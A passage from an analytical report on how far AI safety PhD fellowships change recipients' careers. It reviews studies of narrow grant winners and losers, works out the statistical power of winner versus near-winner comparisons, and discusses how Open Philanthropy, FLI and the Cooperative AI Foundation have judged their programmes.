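Over eight years, narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later funding than narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Winning also improved their chances of becoming professors, but did not measurably increase their publications or citations.

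Earlier winners were 16 percentage points more likely than earlier losers to win a mid-career grant, partly because the losers applied less often. Among those who did apply, 44% of the earlier winners succeeded (26 out of 59) and 25% of the earlier losers did (10 out of 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. The difference in application rates explains between five and eight of the 16 points, depending on the order of the calculation. The losers were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or moved abroad.

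The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) repeated the comparison with more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. According to RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, early winners again did better in later competitions, mainly because they applied more often. The difference at the funding line was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers later won another grant, but near the line the figures were 20% and 18%. Selection bias therefore explained most of the 11-point gap, and chance could explain the rest.

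A well-known paper, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), points the other way. It compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH funding with 623 who narrowly missed. Those who missed were later more likely to write highly cited papers, as if failure had made them stronger. RoRI found the same pattern among people who reapplied, but thinks it is probably due to differences in who chose to reapply. Suppose half of the winners and half of the losers are strong researchers. If all the winners reapply but only the strong losers do, every loser left in the comparison is strong, and losing appears to have helped. The 2019 paper tried to correct for this by removing some winners from the comparison, and the losers still did better. But removing winners can't make the groups alike if losers reapply only when their research is going unusually well.

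A study of safety fellowships could easily make the mistake of following only the near-winners who still publish on AI safety. That would exclude everyone who left the field after being rejected, the people most likely to show that the award mattered.

Evidence that grants improve research output is mixed elsewhere too. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British winners later raised more research income but otherwise did no better overall, although female winners gained more citations than women who did not win. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no added effect on Russian winners' papers, citations or completed doctorates. It argues that productive young scientists would have published more as they matured, with or without a grant.

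### Fellowships during the doctorate

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes the names of its fellows and honorable mentions but not their scores, so Graddy-Reed and colleagues couldn't use a funding line. They compared 1,836 fellows with 1,842 similar honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005, matching them on year, field, gender, earlier publications and type of university. The last column below adjusts for further differences in their backgrounds and departments.

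| Outcome | Fellows | Honorable mentions | Adjusted effect of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the PhD | 87% | 82% | +2.5 points |
| First job was a postdoc | 47% | 41% | +5.7 points |
| First job was in academic research | 54% | 48% | +4.3 points |
| First job was in any kind of research | 86% | 87% | No clear effect |
| First job was on the tenure track | 11% | 11% | No clear effect |

Adjusting for background halved the gap in degree completion between winners and near-winners, to 2.5 percentage points. Some of the remaining gap may also be selection bias, because NSF's panels read reference letters and personal statements that the researchers could not match on. The fellowship seems to have moved people from other research jobs to university ones, without keeping more of them in research.

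Fellows also published more. With credit for each paper split among its co-authors, the award added 0.029 papers, about 11% of the average. Among the top tenth of publishers, it didn't raise the number of papers. That matters to funders who look for academic excellence, as Open Philanthropy did, but the comparison is rough because the top tenth included people who got there by publishing after the award.

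Chandler (2018) used funding cutoffs to study 1,114 students who won Canadian doctoral awards in 2004 and 2005. All received scholarships, and those with higher scores received larger ones. Chandler found no evidence that the larger award affected whether students finished their doctorates within five or nine years.

In Italy, the difference between funded and unfunded students was larger. Nisticò's *The Effect of PhD Funding on Post-degree Research Career and Publication Productivity* found a strong effect on entering a research profession and on publications. Funded students also spent less time on part-time jobs. Universities may give funding to their most promising students, which would exaggerate the effect. But a stipend plausibly matters more to someone who would otherwise work evenings than to someone who already has a smaller stipend, as most AI doctoral students at leading American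 universities do.

*Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the newest study of doctoral funding, uses data on nearly all American science and engineering PhD graduates since 1950. Government support rose and fell at different times in different agencies, and the researchers used this variation to estimate that each extra government-funded trainee adds roughly one extra PhD. If so, government funding either rarely replaces other support or frees that support for other students. That is encouraging, but a government expanding a field can create places that a philanthropist who funds eight students a year does not.

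### Would the results apply to a choice of topic?

These estimates all concern papers, citations, grants, degrees or jobs, but safety funders want to affect what people choose to study. A fellowship could help a student finish a thesis on faster image classifiers and publish two more papers from it without bringing anyone closer to safety research.

Chandler's study comes closest to testing whether funding steers students' choices. The larger Canadian scholarship was available only to students who stayed in Canada, but the study found no evidence that it persuaded them to stay. Choosing a country differs from choosing a topic, and students may have strong personal reasons for either choice. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that students will change their plans to meet a condition attached to more money.

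The NSF results are another reason to doubt that a fellowship can do much to change a student's subject. Fellows were about four percentage points more likely than honorable mentions to publish with their adviser, although the award was supposed to make them more independent. If students keep working closely with their advisers, the adviser's subject will limit their own choice. FLI's rule that every adviser must support the student's safety work may therefore influence what students research more than the stipend does.

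The Dutch results are more useful for predicting retention. Winning encouraged people to keep competing for grants, so a safety award might encourage a committed student to stay in the field and seek more safety funding, even if it didn't change their topic or improve their research.

### How large a test would have to be

A funder could settle much of this by comparing its own fellows with its own near-winners. Suppose it traces 40 of each, and about half of each group would do safety research if the award had no effect. A standard test allows a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. Funders would also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The smallest difference that meets both conditions is

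(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 2.80 × 0.112 = 0.31

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two groups of 40 varies by chance. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The test could therefore reliably detect only a difference of about 31 percentage points or more, such as 35% of near-winners in safety research compared with 66% of fellows. The effects on jobs and degrees described above are all much smaller.

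If the true effect were ten points, the test would detect it only about one time in seven. A result would have to be at least 22 points to be statistically significant, so a funder that published only significant results would report an effect more than twice the real one.

Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between winners and near-winners with 80% power requires about 392 people in each group. Open Philanthropy funded 41 fellows in five classes, and at that rate it would take about 48 years to fund 392.

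A smallest detectable difference of 31 points is optimistic for a comparison at a funding line, because it assumes that the two groups were alike to begin with. If outcomes rise with an applicant's rank, the researcher has to separate the effect of funding from that trend, which makes the estimate less precise. With 40 people ranked above the line and 40 below, allowing for the trend makes the variance of the estimate four times as large and doubles the smallest detectable difference to about 62 points.

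| Design | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 40 above and 40 below a funding line, allowing for rank | 63 points |
| 40 fellows and 40 similar near-winners, half of each group traced | 44 points |
| 40 fellows and 40 similar near-winners, all traced | 31 points |
| 40 fellows and 160 similar near-winners | 25 points |
| 40 and 40, when starting interests explain half the variation in outcomes | 22 points |
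| 100 and 100 | 20 points |
| 400 and 400 | 10 points |

### A better test

The easiest way to improve these comparisons is for the funder to record what applicants want to work on before choosing winners. The fellows traced so far have mostly continued with what they were already doing, so their starting interests should predict much of the outcome. Adjusting for those interests removes variation unrelated to the award. Recording them also lets the funder report retention (committed students who stay in the field) separately from entry (other students who join it). This matters because an award can hardly raise retention if 95% of committed students stay anyway.

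The funder should keep the finalists' scores, the panel's ranking, and a note of every case where staff changed the order. Without these records, nobody can later identify the near-winners. Following more near-winners than fellows helps a little and adds no fellowship costs. But each additional near-winner ranked lower and is less like the fellows, and even an unlimited number would only reduce the smallest detectable difference to 22 points.

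For an evaluation of the NSF fellowship, the research organisation NORC surveyed fellows and honorable mentions from the award years 1994 to 2011. Hoffer, who worked on the evaluation, reports replies from 7,014 fellows and 3,199 honorable mentions. According to NORC (2015), most of those from recent award years were still students in 2012, so the answers about careers came mainly from earlier classes. Because career outcomes take years to appear, safety funders could ask about research topics after two years and about jobs after eight. They could also borrow questions about flexibility and choice during graduate school from the survey in Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation’s Graduate Research Fellowship Program*.

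Pooling applicants from several funders would increase the sample size most. Each funder would compare its own winners and near-winners, and a researcher would then combine the differences, so that one funder's stronger applicants didn't distort the result. The funders would need to use the same definition of safety research and the same follow-up dates. RoRI's six funders did something similar using a secure platform for sharing confidential data.

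Drawing lots would make the comparison more trustworthy and more efficient. Suppose a panel has ten awards. It gives four to outstanding candidates, finds 12 others it can't tell apart, and picks six of those 12 at random. The six winners and six losers differ only by luck, so the researcher doesn't need to adjust for rank. The comparison excludes the four outstanding candidates, so each round adds six people to each group, and it would take seven rounds to reach 40 in each.

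In *Marginal Effects of Merit Aid for Low-Income Students*, Angrist, Autor and Pallais worked with a private funder, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, to assign college aid at random among thousands of Nebraska high school graduates. The aid raised degree completion by about eight points among students aiming for four-year colleges. By the calculation above, detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 600 people in each group, so no safety fellowship could have detected it alone.

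### Objections to the test

If a panel can't tell which of 12 applicants are stronger but has to choose six, whatever it uses to break the tie may be no fairer than a lottery. Some applicants would still find it unfair to lose a fellowship that way. The funder would have to tell applicants about the lottery in advance and never use it to turn down someone the panel clearly preferred.

A more serious worry is that a random draw would waste the panel's judgement. Ginther and Heggeness found that reviewers' scores predicted later NIH awards better than staff discretion did, so the rankings are informative. That is a reason to restrict the draw to a narrow band of applicants. But a narrower band leaves fewer people in the test, so the funder has to decide how many slightly weaker choices it will accept to learn whether the programme works.

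Rejected applicants may not want a funder to track their careers. The funder can ask for permission on the application form, make clear that refusing won't affect the decision, and pay people to answer the later surveys. It should report how many people in each group it couldn't track. It should also ask near-winners privately what other funding they found, because publishing their names, as NSF does, would give them some of the prestige that the fellowship is supposed to provide.

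A comparison with too few people could also lead a funder to end a good programme. If 40 fellows and 40 near-winners had the same outcomes, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 22 percentage points worse to 22 points better, so a board would be wrong to read the result as "no effect". The funder can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how large an effect would justify the cost, and by publishing the whole interval.

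Averages can miss exceptional people, and no sample size fully solves this problem. If a programme's value comes mainly from one fellow in 50 who transforms the field, a comparison of how many people do safety research will barely reflect that value. Detailed case studies might help, but they again require guessing what that person would have done without the funding.

Time is the biggest practical obstacle. A lottery among students starting in 2027 would produce little data on jobs before the mid-2030s, and neither of the two fellowships is taking applications now. Open Philanthropy's old competitions could provide an answer much sooner. If Coefficient Giving still has the finalists' rankings from 2018 to 2022, it could look up the near-winners in a few months, using the same rules as for the fellows. The result could rule out only very large effects, but the search would require little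 more than staff time, since the fellowship money is already spent and the careers have already happened.

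## How the funders judged their programmes

Neither Open Philanthropy nor the Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears to have published an evaluation of what its fellowship achieved, though either may have done one privately. Their public statements mostly describe how they chose fellows and what they hoped for, and FLI has also praised what its fellows went on to do.

Neither selection criteria nor lists of jobs and papers measure the effect of the money, which takes a comparison with people such as near-winners.

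### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Open Philanthropy's award pages describe fellows as they were when they won. In 2025, the page for the class of 2022 still listed Adam Gleave as a fifth-year student, two years after he finished his PhD.

The programme's guidance for applicants comes closest to setting a standard for success. In it, Open Philanthropy says its basic aim is to enable excellent researchers "to think through for themselves" which work is most valuable. No list of fellows' career destinations could show that the programme had failed by this standard.

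The guidance also includes example topics, which are easier to check. Most of these topics concern alignment, and many fall under reward learning (teaching a system goals too complex to write down), reliability in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and interpretability. Six of the 11 fellows traced from the first three classes work on reliability or interpretability, but all six were already interested in these topics when they won their fellowships. This version of the guidance mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so it dates from after those classes.

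Open Philanthropy planned to evaluate its grants. In 2018, the year of the first fellows, its teams for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare wrote internal reviews of their impact. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Holden Karnofsky announced a new function to assess such reviews with some independence. He hoped that by 2020 it would give a much better picture of at least one or two groups of grants.

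A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he reported that one case study was complete and several shorter ones were in progress. The studies covered cases where staff already thought the funding had plausibly had a significant impact, so even a full set would have overrepresented successes. Open Philanthropy kept them private, often because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. The review mentions the AI fellows only to welcome a second class and to note that fellows were guests at a retreat.

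Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" impact evaluation by the time of its next review, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. Karnofsky attributed this to staff changes and a greater focus on finding new causes, and expected no significant progress in 2021. In 2019 it was too early to judge the fellows' careers because most were still students, but by 2021 the first of them were finishing their doctorates.

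Open Philanthropy's list of fellowship grants ends with the class of 2022, and no public explanation has turned up. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the funder used open calls in 2022 to find hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects. Those calls may have replaced the fellowship, but nothing public confirms it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since gained a reason to prefer faster programmes. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026, its head of AI safety grants warns that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A student starting a doctorate in 2027 would finish around 2032. This concern may not explain a decision made around 2022, and Coefficient Giving doesn't connect the two.

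Coefficient Giving points to MATS, the short training programme, when describing its successes in training people for AI safety. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS, whose first round had five participants, and cites MATS's own figure that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The letter's summary of Coefficient Giving's biggest wins doesn't include the AI Fellowship. The chief executive writes that many of the most important grantees did not seem important at first. That is a good argument for making many early grants, but a funder can judge the strategy only by also counting the grants that failed.

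The two funders also disagree about what counts as success. The letter cites as a point in MATS's favour that its alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies, whereas FLI discourages its fellows from taking such jobs.

### The 2020 survey

The most detailed evidence Open Philanthropy has published about careers comes from a survey it ran between September and November 2020. It asked people who were doing or considering work on the long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention, what had led them there. Open Philanthropy ran the survey to help it make better grants to support such people and increase their number, according to Rose in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

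The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and whose promise had become much clearer since mid-2017. As a rough test, advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being magically barred from the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and offered each $200. Of these, 217 (about 90%) replied, even though the form took around three hours.

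Respondents began by writing down what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked about four main factors. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups from a list, and named the three that had helped them most. Staff calculated four measures of influence:

| Measure | What it counts | Did respondents see a list first? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Respondents who brought something up at all | No |
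| Top factors | How often something was among a person's main factors | No |
| Top influences | How often something was among a person's top three from the list | Yes |
| Impact points | Ratings from −10 ("hindered a lot") to +10 ("helped a lot") | Yes |

"Slightly helped" was worth 1 point and "helped" was worth 3. The corresponding hindrance ratings were worth −1 and −3. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for one organisation, staff averaged the two scores, giving (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.

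Staff also calculated a version of each measure that gave more weight to people whose careers they expected to do more good. A respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as ten people with a weight of 10. The weights were private guesses by staff and advisers. They are useful if a few people do most of the good, but they also make the results partly circular, because an organisation scores well by helping people the advisers already rate highly. OpenAI scored much higher when responses were weighted, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had helped them.

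The answers depended heavily on how the survey asked the question. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second on the measures that gave respondents a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of it themselves. It could see who gave each answer, and some respondents may have credited it for other organisations it funded. Open Philanthropy suggested that readers mostly ignore its ranking.

The survey's written findings include no result for graduate funding, although Open Philanthropy reports that 39% of respondents, or about 85 people, had a doctorate or were working on one. One question listed "scholarships/early financial support" among nine kinds of help that might have been very useful. But Open Philanthropy defined this to include money for independent work and new projects, so the answers don't show how useful PhD funding was on its own.

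The survey was also too early to provide much evidence about the AI Fellowship. Rose thinks most of the influences it recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, and the first fellows won their awards in 2018.

A larger problem is that the survey was, in Rose's words, "primarily data about success stories". Suppose one programme funds 100 students and 20 end up in AI safety, while another funds 25 and 20 of those do. A survey of people in AI safety would find 20 grateful alumni from each, so the programmes would look equally good. The survey would not have been sent to the 80 students from the first programme and the five from the second who ended up elsewhere. To find the share who stayed, a funder has to start from everyone it paid for. Open Philanthropy already has the names of all 41 AI Fellows, so it could look them all up.

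### What "a good rate" rested on

In early 2022, the Open Philanthropy team that tries to bring more people into work on the long-term future said it had become more confident in its past grants. Claire Zabel, who led the team, wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that its grantees mostly seemed to be "bringing in promising people to work on longtermist projects at a good rate". She spoke only for her team. The AI Fellowship belonged to a different focus area, although Asya Bergal, who posted its 2021 call for applications, was on Zabel's team.

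Zabel based her confidence on the 2020 survey, some unpublished analysis and her growing familiarity with the grantees. Enough survey respondents had said that the projects her team funded helped them significantly, including when the survey had not named those projects.

This evidence supports a claim about cost better than one about retention. A funder that spends $1 million and gains five good researchers has paid $200,000 for each, however many others dropped out. That figure is misleading if the five would have come anyway, or if the programme harmed the people who left. Survey respondents could only guess when asked whether something else could have had a similar effect on them.

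The survey was also out of date as a guide to new spending. Zabel's team committed about $17 million in 2019 and about $60 million in 2021, mostly after the years that the survey covers best. If the early grants went to the best opportunities, later money may have achieved less per dollar. Zabel thought that the best tenth of the team's grants had at least ten times as much impact per dollar as the worst tenth, so the average could be good even if many grants were poor.

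Zabel concluded that the team should spend less time evaluating opportunities and more time creating them. She argued that a funder is likely to learn much less from the fifth evaluation of a grantee than from the first, and that capable people's time had become scarcer than money. She was also concerned that a focus on measurable results would favour grants with impressive numbers or prestigious people. Fellowships are especially prone to this problem because fellows' professorships are easier to count than their useful ideas.

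These are fair reasons not to re-examine every grant, but they don't show that the team's confidence was justified. Zabel did say she would become a lot more pessimistic about much of the team's work if the community showed no early signs of faster growth within a year or two. The funders rarely said what could prove their other statements about results wrong.

Coefficient Giving now approves grants even faster, because it has shortened its investigations and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, AI security and training people for the field in 2026, up from $168 million in 2024. Less checking before a grant probably lets more mistakes through, which makes checking afterwards more valuable. Those later checks would take staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on its impact.

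### The Future of Life Institute's praise and pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact" on its page *Fellowships*. The page mentions critical research, jobs at leading institutions and a stronger supply of talent for the field, but names no fellow or paper and gives no figures.

Some fellows' careers, such as Stephen Casper's, fit the description, but they don't show what the fellowship added. It is also early to call the impact lasting, since only two of the ten PhD fellows funded solely by FLI have a confirmed doctorate.

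FLI doesn't say whether its "leading institutions" include Anthropic and xAI, where two of its fellows have worked. If they do, FLI is taking credit for the kind of move its donation pledge now discourages.

FLI announced on the same page that it will take no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction. It has set no timeline. The pause covers the technical PhD fellowship and the awards for postdoctoral researchers and for work on US-China AI governance. The last PhD round was for the class of 2026. If FLI reopened applications in autumn 2027 and kept the same calendar, the next class would be the class of 2028.

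FLI has not said what prompted the reassessment or whether it will publish the results. A funder can stop a successful programme when it finds a better use for the money, so the pause is not evidence that the fellowship failed. But it gives FLI an unusually good opportunity to follow up its fellows and finalists before it decides.

### From living costs to research costs

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems with different goals can cooperate, has kept its PhD fellowship open but changed what it pays for. Its 2024 call offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs. *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers no living stipend or tuition "this year". Fellows instead get $7,000 a year for computing and conference travel, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and access to the foundation's events and researchers.

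The foundation gives no reason for the change. It is still taking applications until 20 December 2026, and students who already have funding can apply.

The new award can't do everything the old one did. Students can't live on a computing budget, so the fellowship is unlikely to bring anyone into a doctorate who couldn't otherwise afford one. It also won't free students from relying on an adviser's grant, because the adviser or university still pays the stipend. It could help students who already have a stipend run larger experiments, meet collaborators or choose a cooperative AI project over another.

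The money is also less likely to displace other funding, although many advisers pay for computing and travel. The award costs much less too, as the two yearly budgets for five students total $38,000, slightly less than one full stipend under the old terms. To achieve as much per dollar, the new award therefore needs to be only about a fifth as likely to change a student's research. For example, if a stipend changed what one student in two worked on, a research budget would only need to change what one in ten worked on.

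A funder could also measure the effect of a research budget sooner, by looking at what students publish over the next two years and whether they ran experiments or formed collaborations they otherwise couldn't have. This would be less informative than their later careers about whether they stay in the field.

The foundation asks applicants one question about what would happen otherwise: how likely is it that very similar work would happen soon if their research did not go ahead? The answer helps the foundation choose neglected research, but it doesn't show whether the applicant needs the fellowship to do the work. A student might have a project that nobody else would attempt and be certain to do it even without the $7,000.

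### A minimal public evaluation

BERI, a non-profit that gives practical help to university research groups, has published a survey asking what would have happened to projects without its help, a question the fellowship funders could also ask. In January 2022 it surveyed 58 people connected to its university collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. They reported that 35% of the projects BERI helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their time. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and people may flatter an organisation whose help they want again. Still, the survey estimates how much difference BERI's help made, which a list of projects cannot show.

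An even simpler first step would be for a fellowship funder to publish where every fellow and every unsuccessful finalist ended up, and to judge both groups by a definition of success fixed before looking at the outcomes. Fixing the definition first matters because a different one can completely change the results, as with Open Philanthropy's first three classes.

| Decision to make before looking | Example of a rule |
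|---|---|
| What counts as safety research | Work whose stated aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI |
| Safety jobs at AI companies | Count as safety research, but also appear on a separate line |
| Starting point | The research aim in the original application |
| When to measure | Six years after the award |
| People nobody can trace | Stay in the total as "not found" |

A funder that objects to lab jobs could set a different second rule. Readers who disagreed with that rule could still recalculate the result from the separate line.

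The evaluation itself could fit in a small table. The figures below are invented.

| Six years later | Fellows | Finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 40 |
| Began in safety research | 15 | 15 |
| Of these, confirmed still in it | 12 | 10 |
| Began elsewhere | 25 | 25 |
| Of these, confirmed in safety research now | 6 | 4 |
| Not found, from either starting point | 3 | 6 |

In this example, 18 fellows (45%) and 14 finalists (35%) are confirmed to be doing safety research, a gap of ten points. If the three missing fellows have left the field and all six missing finalists are in it, the finalists lead by five points. In the opposite case, the fellows lead by 17.5 points. The funder therefore has to search for finalists as carefully as for fellows, even though fellows are easier to contact. Even after a careful search, the funder could rule out only large effects with groups this small.

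If two people independently classified all 80 careers, spending an hour on each, the work would take only 160 hours, or about four weeks of one person's working time. Respondents to the 2020 survey spent roughly 650 hours on it in total, and Open Philanthropy offered them up to $43,400 in total.

Funders have given sensible reasons for keeping other results private. Open Philanthropy withheld the full survey rankings because readers might judge low-scoring organisations too harshly, and Karnofsky's case studies relied on frank conversations. Neither reason applies to a table of totals drawn mostly from public career pages. A funder could publish the table without naming the finalists, and could combine several classes so that readers couldn't identify them.
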